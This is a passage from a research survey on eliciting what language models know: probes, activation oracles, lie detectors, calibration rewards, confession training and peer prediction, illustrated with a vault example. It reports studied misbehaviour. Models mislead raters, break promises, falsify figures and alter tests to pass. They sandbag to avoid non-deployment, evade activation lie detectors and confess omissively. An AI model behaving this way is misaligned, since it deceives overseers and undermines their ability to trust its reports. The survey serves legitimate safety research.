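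Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful for large crowdsourcing projects. The two papers disagree mainly because of the low-effort signal. Without such a signal, careless raters earn nothing when scored against each other, so even a rare trusted report can lead them to report honestly. The comparison also assumes that the evaluators want honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. If they accept honesty as one equilibrium among several, and have good reason to think that the raters will start out honest, peer prediction may need no checks at all.

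Opening the vault on random nights is a check of this kind, and where evaluators can do it, it gives a stronger guarantee than comparing reports. If no inspection would reveal a fact, other agents' reports may be the only outside evidence evaluators can score. Those reports help only if the agents who write them know the fact and are already reporting it.

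## The case for reading beliefs inside the model, and doubts that there are beliefs to read

Every method discussed so far scores or trains a model on what it says. Evaluators can also look at every number the model computes on the way to an answer, which they couldn't do with a weather forecaster or a restaurant critic. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that evaluators should look for a language model's beliefs in these internal computations. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them according to a Brier score, but a language model can't receive the money and might not want it. But researchers can record the model's internal state, change part of it to see what happens, and then start again with a model that remembers nothing.

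The vault camera shows the same picture on safe and tampered nights, but the predictor's internal state presumably differs, because on tampered nights the predictor has inferred that the camera will play old footage. The evaluators still have to find out what the difference means.

### Fitting a probe

A language model represents each word of a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. A *probe* is a small, separate model that takes the activations from one layer and estimates something from them, such as whether a statement is true. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

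p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b).

Here the h's are the activations, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements they have labelled true or false. Training the probe does not change the language model.

A probe is a kind of reporter, so its training data can also fail to distinguish whether the diamond is there from whether the camera will show it. Suppose the predictor has two activations. The first is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it is gone. The second is 3 if the camera will show a diamond and −3 if it will show an empty stand. The evaluators train a probe on equal numbers of safe nights and open thefts, with a small penalty on large weights. Either activation alone would separate these nights perfectly, and the probe uses both, with weights in the ratio 1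 to 3. If the weights are 1 and 3, the weighted sum is 10 on a safe night and −10 after an open theft. On a tampered night, when the diamond is gone but the camera shows one, the sum is −1 + 9 = 8, so the probe wrongly reports that the diamond is there.

If the two activations swapped sizes, the total on a tampered night would be −8 and the probe would be right. So what the probe learns depends on which signal is stronger inside the predictor, and the labels do not affect that. If the evaluators also included tampered nights and labelled them from the camera, training would favour the camera signal whatever its size.

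### Learning without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". The probe gives these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. To keep the probe from just detecting the word "yes", the researchers first subtract the average activations of all the "yes" statements from the activations of each one, and do the same for the "no" statements.

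"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a probe, trained without correct labels, on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of those sets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Putting wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is limited evidence that the probe reads what a model believes, because most of the other models were not misled. Correctly answered questions also had much the same effect on UnifiedQA, so the unfamiliar format may simply have confused it.

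Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would be so consistent. But in the vault example, "the camera will show a diamond" is just as consistent. On a tampered night it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, for a loss of zero. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that arbitrary features can pass this test. In their experiments, unsupervised probes found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. The researchers expect future unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

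Probes trained on labels had already failed at a simpler task, judging negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and similar subjects, using activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject they had not trained on. When the researchers negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlates with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones.

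Some later probes carry over better to new settings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain text from Llama 3.3 70B still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time in a chat format. The paper warns that such a probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

### Alice, Bob and the truth

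To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice. When the name is Bob, it makes a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

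In the main test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tried them on Bob's hard ones. They measured how often a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best kind of probe scored 0.79 on average. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best kind recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training.

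On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either one. Probes on the middle layers mostly matched the correct answer even when the model was answering as Bob. Probes on later layers, closer to the output, sometimes matched Bob's answer instead. Unsupervised probes rarely matched Bob's answer, but they were less accurate overall.

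This is encouraging, because the method could have picked up either the truth or the model's own output, and it usually picked up the truth. But the vault's evaluators have to worry that it will pick up what the picture will show instead. The quirky models learned the simple rules behind Bob's mistakes in a short final round of training, whereas the predictor in the vault has spent its whole training learning to forecast the picture. What the picture will show may therefore be much more prominent in the predictor's activations than Bob's answers were in the quirky models.

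### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), had provided a closer match to the vault a few months earlier. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a vault starts with a diamond inside, and a protector and a robber then act on the vault. Three measurements check how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A robber can take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, and someone can rewrite the function that prints the description.

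A language model learns to predict the measurements. In "trusted" programs, which use only simple actions, the measurements are always right. In "untrusted" ones, all three measurements may show the diamond as present when it is gone, and the researchers withhold the correct labels during training. A detection method then has to score real successes higher than fake ones.

One of the better methods uses failed tampering attempts. If the hardness reading suggests a diamond and the shine reading does not, somebody has probably interfered. The researchers train a probe to tell such cases from trusted ones and hope it also detects successful tampering. This method needs no labelled examples of successful tampering, but the probe would have little to learn from if tampering never failed.

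On the Python vaults, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the truth. On another dataset, made up of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect. When the task was to judge whether a program that passed its tests was correct, no method beat the simplest baselines.

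Probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing; that is, they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe trained on easy cases will identify the truth in hard ones. Roger and colleagues also used fixed examples, so no model was trying to evade detection.

### Questions for an oracle

A probe answers one kind of question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer any question about another model's activations. They insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question in ordinary words. The roughly one million training examples included questions about what instructions the model had received, whether a statement was true, and which words came just before or after the point where the activations were taken.

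The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended this to a set of models with different kinds of secret. The oracles had never trained on activations from such models, but they named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. For models that follow a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. A much simpler method, letting the model finish a sentence such as "The secret is", still beat the oracles on one of the three kinds of secret.

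Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that sampling twenty answers and checking how often they agree partly remedies this. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. Special training may not be necessary. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a method without it that came close to an oracle on secret words and did better at identifying the gender a model assumed its user to be.

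All of an oracle's training questions have answers that its developers know. An oracle could do well on most of them by answering as a well-informed reader of the text would. The secret-word test is evidence that oracles do more than this, since no reader could find the word in the prompt. But the test doesn't show how an oracle would answer a question on which the model and its developers disagree.

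Some newer methods depend less on labelled answers. After a first round of training on example descriptions, one model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from those words, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. This closely resembles the contest proposals that rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI guess the predictor's internal state, and it could fail in the same way if the descriptions contained a hidden code. Descriptions can also contain invented claims, so *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) measures how useful a description is separately from whether the original text supports it.

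### Secrets that training put there

It is unclear whether the models in many of these tests were hiding anything. A model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial, or may produce it as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

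They therefore trained 13 new models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of them had learned in training that its user was a woman. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it reasoned that the user was female and wrote *allée*, the feminine form of "gone". But it said it had no information when asked directly about the user's gender.

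The table compares three lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Each figure is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
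| Classifier using its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers about 75% of the time, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they might be useful as one tool among several.

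They also point out that testing lie detectors is circular. To know that a model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which already requires some kind of lie detector. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on beliefs they can read in some way. In a much more capable model, the beliefs that matter to an evaluator may be the ones that no current method can read.

Other tests showed that results depend heavily on the model tested. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Qwen3 models, which know facts about sensitive topics but have learned to conceal them. The most effective ways to bring those facts out included writing the start of the model's reply and training the model to be honest, and none involved reading its activations. But in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), every elicitation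 method the researchers tried failed on a model that withholds what it knows about flaws in code. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can train a model to evade a detector that reads its activations.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. In the vault example, "the camera shows a diamond" is true but misleading on a night when someone has tampered with the camera. Checking the predictor's statements for lies would therefore not be enough, and evaluators would have to read the answer to their question from its activations.

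### What would make it a belief

Some researchers doubt that there are any beliefs to read. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a model can predict the next word without knowing the fact the finished sentence states. For example, a model may expect "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi lies. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution rewarded having descendants, and people came to form true beliefs on many subjects because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the arguments that a language model can only parrot text or rely on memorised shortcuts.

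These replies show that a model could have beliefs, but not which of its internal states are beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The last column applies them to a rival state that records what the evaluators would conclude.

| Standard | What it requires | Would the rival pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | Yes, on questions that the evaluators can check |
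| Coherence | It respects logic and does not change when somebody rephrases the question | Yes, if the evaluators are consistent |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Possibly |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | Yes, when the model forecasts what people will say |

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge part of this problem. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online. Even together, then, coherence and accuracy are not enough to show that an internal representation is a belief.

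Use is a more promising criterion because researchers can test it by changing a state and seeing whether the model's answers get worse. In the vault example, the evaluators could look for a state that, when changed, alters the forecast of what an inspector would find on opening the vault but not the forecast of the picture. A state that only records what viewers of the picture will believe would fail this test. But nobody understands a large model's overall algorithm well enough to say in general how it should use a belief. A deceptive model also does better with true beliefs, but it uses them differently than an honest one does.

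Representing other people's beliefs may also help a capable predictor. To forecast a robbery, it might track what the thief and the guard think, and what an expert would think after studying the footage. If the expert would be right about every night in training, a reporter that reads the expert's simulated beliefs passes every check in training but gives the wrong answer about a later theft that the expert would miss. The predictor might also contain parts that produce conflicting conclusions, like a committee whose members disagree. Reading the conclusion of one influential part would then usually give the right answer, but that conclusion would not be the predictor's belief. These possibilities are speculative, but a method that has to work in the worst case must deal with them. An honest reporter needs to find the right representation as well as translate it into human concepts.

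### When there is no belief to report

On some questions, a model may have no belief at all. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies in which, for example, Maria Silva's favourite food might be pizza. The models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. If a model answers "pizza" when asked for Maria's favourite food, but "no" when asked whether it is pizza, it is hard to say which answer is its belief, and there may be no fact of the matter.

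Having no determinate belief is different from being unsure. Someone who thinks a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads has a definite belief and can report it. If a model has no determinate belief, an honest answer is undefined, because there is no belief for the answer to match. The complaint that scores don't reward the model for saying what it knows then doesn't apply, since there is nothing for it to withhold. But a score based on evaluators' judgments can still reward a confident invention over an admission that the model has no view.

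The doubt that there are beliefs to read applies only to questions on which a model has no determinate belief, and such questions may become rarer. Ren and colleagues found that larger models' answers to related questions agree more often. We do not yet know how often more capable models have determinate beliefs about things that no person can check.

The predictor may have a belief about the diamond on some nights and not on others, although the examples so far assumed that it always works out whether the thieves take it. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera will play old footage, it can forecast the picture without working out what happens to the diamond. If it only has to forecast the picture, training gives it no reason to form a belief about the diamond on those nights. The evaluators could give it a reason by also scoring its forecasts of something that depends on the theft,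 such as the result of a later inspection.

The model could hardly predict a detailed feed, though, without representing the fact that the footage is old. It could then honestly answer the question "Is the camera showing what is in the room?", and that answer would be enough to reject the plan. But scoring the model's answers to this question is open to the same objection as scoring its predictions.

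## Do models trained on feedback learn what the evaluator will accept?

The theory shows that training can produce a human simulator, especially when evaluators make predictable mistakes, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Researchers can study this with language models by using a flawed or limited evaluator to grade a model, then asking the model questions they know the answers to.

### Rewards with a Brier term

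Developers often train models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for each answer that matches an answer key and 0 for any other. A wrong guess costs nothing under this reward, so models tend to become overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to

a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. A model whose answer has a probability p of matching does best to state p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best to give its likeliest answer.

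They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some of the relevant paragraphs. The table compares the results on similar questions with the average over six unfamiliar question sets, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

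| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, new | Calibration error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | **0.03** | 56.2% | **0.21** |

Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Compared with the ordinary reward, the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on familiar problems and from 0.49 to 0.25 on new tasks. These are large gains, and the improvement partly carried over to subjects the model had not trained on. But an error of 0.21 is still high, and on new tasks the model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 1.

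If the Brier term has too much weight, a model can get a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose than by giving its best answer. Suppose its best answer has a 30% chance of being right, and it states a confidence of 30%. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the expected reward is 0.09, compared with 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong with a stated confidence of 0. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for the best answer falls to −0.12, while the wrong answer still gets 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to answer wrongly on purpose during training. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters on questions like those in the first experiment.

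| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When trained on the Brier score alone, the model learned to answer every question wrong and report a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated. With the double weight, it gave up mainly on the harder questions, as expected from the algebra, sometimes by answering "Unknown". Analysing the incentives therefore predicted the results of training fairly well, at least where one behaviour clearly scored higher than another.

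All these rewards depend only on whether an answer matches the key. *RL-ARC* (October 2026), a successor, also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning, but it still compares the final answer with a key. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may affect the confidence a model learns to state.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels. With clean labels, the model's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With random errors in 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. The errors lowered confidence relative to accuracy by about 11, 19 and 31 points, roughly as expected if the model were forecasting the labels. The evidence is limited because the researchers did only one run at each error rate and also used corrupted labels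 to adjust the model's confidence after training.

An answer key can be misleading even if it contains no mistakes. If 60% of raters choose one label, a majority vote records that label every time, and a model that is well calibrated to the majority labels will give it a probability near 100%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the gap between such a model's confidence and the actual probability that a rater chooses the label grows as raters disagree more.

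### Approval and correctness

When there is no answer key, developers often use a reward that stands in for human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared an imperfect reward of this kind with one given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed all their tests. People then judged the answers and programs, and could say they were unsure.

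The imperfect reward taught the model to persuade people even when it was wrong. The reward for correctness made the model right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, because the model had not been rewarded for explaining its answers convincingly. So either approval or correctness can improve without the other, and the choice of reward affects which one does. But developers don't have the option of rewarding correctness when the model reports a latent fact.

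In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how much of an evaluator's error a more capable model would copy. They replaced the human evaluator with a small language model, trained a much larger model on its labels, and tested the larger model against correct answers held out from training. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 80% of the time when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels. The large model trained on the small model's labels has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%.

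On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor, raised this to nearly 80%. The large model did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. It recovered only 30–40% of the gap even with two improvements, one of which used correct labels to decide when to stop training.

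The large models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' errors. When the gap in ability was large, a large model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the model fitted the weak labels more closely. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

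Yet larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, which seems to count against the fear that more capable models will be better at simulating their evaluators. But the students had trained on vast amounts of human writing and had never trained to predict small language models. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model may therefore find it much easier to copy a human evaluator than their students found it to copy a small model. The students had also probably seen many of the tasks in human text, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

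Later theory has clarified when the method should work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits are the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and training the student too long on the supervisor's labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies how weak labels might draw out something the student already knows. It assumes that earlier training has given the student a representation of the features that matter for the task. For the vault, the assumption would be that the predictor already represents whether the diamond is there, in a form that training can easily use.

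### What the grader wants

A grader in reinforcement learning rewards some things over others, and a capable model may work out which. This differs from training on a small supervisor's labels, since that supervisor has no preferences for a student to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues tried to measure how far models act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, and the experiment on broken promises described earlier was part of that larger effort.

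A model that tries to please its grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The human simulator and the direct reporter have the same tie. The researchers broke it by changing what the model believed about the grader. As in the promise experiment, two copies of a model trained on invented documents with opposite preferences. Here the preferences could be trivial, such as single quotation marks in Python code for graders and double ones for users. The documents described only the preferences, and never showed a model acting on them. The measure was

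(share of programs with single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers double quotes).

A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference. The documents have to include an opposing preference because, in early trials, they described only one party's preference and the models inferred that the others shared it.

To check the measure, the researchers trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. It worked less well on three other tests, where the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader.

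They then applied it to four versions of o3 from the same training run as before. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the preference between them changed comparatively little during the run, so later versions had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

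The late version already broke promises before it read any documents, at a rate close to the 87% measured after it learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early and late versions differed in the same way in a second test, in which a model could falsify figures in a report to regulators.

Training that explicitly rewards cheating strengthened the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks that the models could pass by altering the tests. On one stylistic choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

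The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may have had side effects. Still, it is the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks an evaluator will reward. This dependence may not show in what the model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

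A model that seeks reward differs slightly from a human simulator because its answer depends on how it expects to be graded. On a night when someone had tampered with the camera, it would say "the diamond is there" if it expected the evaluators to grade its answer by the picture, but "gone" if it expected somebody to open the vault. A simulator would say "there" in both cases, because that is how it learned to answer. The o3 experiments included no questions about hidden facts, so they don't show that seeking reward produces false answers of this kind.

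### From easy questions to hard ones

Christiano and colleagues considered a reporter trained on questions that people could answer and then used on harder ones. Several studies have found that ordinary skills carry over from easy questions to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on questions from primary-school science to university level. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Since hard questions are costly to label and their labels contain more errors, easy training data could even be the better choice.

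The transfer does not always happen. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model got worse at solving problems when they changed from easy in training to hard in testing, and also when they changed from hard to easy. Difficulty may therefore be only part of the reason, since any change in the kind of problem could hurt performance.

These results are encouraging for accuracy, but they are weak evidence of which reporter a model has learned. Some people knew the answers to the university questions, and people like them wrote much of the models' training text. So if a model learned from easy questions to give the answers a knowledgeable person would give, it would pass the hard test too. Distinguishing it from a direct reporter would require including some hard questions that knowledgeable people get wrong.

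### Training models to confess

Confessions come closer to the problem, because they concern something a model may have reason to hide. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After answering, the model is asked to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate judge scores the report for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another by admitting it.

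On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. The total seems to include cases in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in half the cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from confusion about the instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed.

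In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge that scored them was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

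This result matters because the comparison of losses might suggest that both outputs would learn to exploit the judge. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting a cheat is easier than hiding it. If a false report fools the judge half the time, an honest confession gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. On this account, the confession made the hidden fact observable, because a judge that cannot spot a miscounted sentence for itself can usually check one that somebody points out.

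The same arithmetic shows where the method could fail. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues imagined subtle tampering that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing, while an honest explanation has a 5% chance of confusing it. If an accepted report earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, hiding the tampering earns 0.999 on average and confessing it earns 0.95. The developers could penalize omissions that the judge discovers, but the penalty would have to exceed 49 points for confessing to earn more on average. No penalty would be large enough if the judge never noticed the tampering.

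Barak and colleagues replied that they were exploring judges with more computing time than the model and heavy penalties for failing to confess any tampering. They also argued that a model is safer confessing if it cannot perfectly predict what the judge will believe. This argument is plausible for current models and obvious cheats, but it is less reassuring about the predictor in the vault, which is assumed to know exactly which thefts will leave the picture looking normal.

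Commenters also disagreed about what a model has already learned when feedback training begins. One suggested that a language model already contains something like an honest character, learned from human writing, and that training only has to strengthen it, so occasional mistakes by the judge would do little harm. Another replied that the judge's consistent biases matter more than its occasional mistakes, and that a model's early training involves far more predicting what people will say than describing its own internal state. Both accept that the outcome depends on which habit is stronger at the start, which nobody has measured.

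Other work supports the idea that admissions carry over to new situations. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also became more willing to reveal hidden objectives when asked. However, the researchers had put those objectives in the prompt, and they caution that objectives acquired in training might behave differently. Their method also needs a model that can put its objective into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest character in a separate set of weights and switches it off while the model does its ordinary work, so that the honesty training can't affect that work.

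A confession can also be false. Cooney and colleagues asked language models about traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four such traits on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some models may therefore admit to whatever the questioner seems to suspect. This is the same failure as simulating an evaluator, but it produces a false alarm instead of false reassurance.

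Barak and colleagues report an exception to the gains from confession training. In one test, a model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. On this test, the model failed to confess fully more often after the training than before. In most of these cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. The researchers call these cases borderline, but the cases show that a model can truthfully report what it did and still leave out why. Confessions also follow a fixed form, so a model might answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that the questions don't cover.

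### An experiment that could separate the two reporters

In each of these studies, the researchers could judge whether a model answered honestly only if they knew the answer themselves, so none of the studies could test how a model answers when it knows something that no person does. The experiments on o3 avoid this problem only because they don't ask about facts. A low rate of detected lies may also partly reflect what researchers can detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its own tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

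An artificial world whose observers share a blind spot, like the one suggested earlier for testing Scientist AI, would help here too. It could contain many vaults, and written comments by observers who know about fake screens but have never heard of a trick that corrupts the camera's memory. Researchers would train a model from scratch to predict the pictures, the comments and the readings of a sensor. The readings would depend on whether the diamond was there, but no observer would know this. If the model predicted the readings correctly on nights when thieves used the memory trick, that would be good evidence that it had worked out what happened to the diamond. The researchers would then train a reporter only on nights that the observers judged correctly, and test it on nights when thieves used the memory trick.

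The researchers could also use Højmark and colleagues' method. They would give documents to two copies of the finished reporter. One copy's documents would say that the observers have just learned to recognise the memory trick, and the other's would say that the observers still know nothing about it. Both sets would state the same frequency of thefts. The table shows what three kinds of reporter would say after a theft that used the trick.

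| Reporter | Observers know the trick | Observers don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reporter | Gone | Gone |
| Human simulator | Gone | There |
| Reporter that copies the picture | There | There |

Whether the diamond is there doesn't depend on what the observers know, so an honest answer should not change between the columns. A changed answer could therefore reveal a simulator, even in a real system where nobody knows the right answer. An unchanged answer would prove less, because it could also come from a reporter that copies the picture, or from one that simulates a fixed idea of an evaluator and ignores the new documents. Training on the documents might also fail to change what the reporter believes about the observers, or a capable model might recognise the documents as a test. The researchers could measure how often such errors occur in the artificial world, where they could compare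 each result with the truth.

They could also vary how many of the observers' comments the model reads before it becomes a reporter. If reading more comments made models more likely to become simulators, the finding that larger students copy their supervisors less would offer little reassurance about models trained on human writing. If even models that predicted the observers almost perfectly became direct reporters, Christiano and colleagues' worry that simulating the observers is easier to learn than reporting directly would look much weaker.

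## Can AI systems serve as independent checks on each other?

When people can't tell whether a model's answer is true, developers often ask another AI model to judge it. But a capable model can mislead a judge that knows less, just as it can mislead a person. Peer prediction gives the judge the easier task of predicting one model's answer from another's. It works only if the other models' answers provide evidence about the truth that the evaluators don't already have.

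### Predicting Bob from Alice

Qiu and colleagues give several models, the participants, the same question. In each round one participant is the *source*, another is the *target*, and a separate model, the *expert*, tries to predict the target's answer. The prompt calls the source Alice and the target Bob. The expert sees three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The researchers record the probability it gives to Bob's answer, word for word, and then repeat the exercise without Alice's answers. Alice's score is

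log P(Bob's answer | question, Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer | question).

Suppose Alice and Bob are each right 80% of the time, like the two raters in the earlier example. If Alice is honest, her average score is the mutual information between their answers, 0.096 bits. If she reverses her answer and the expert treats it as honest, her average score falls to −0.30 bits.

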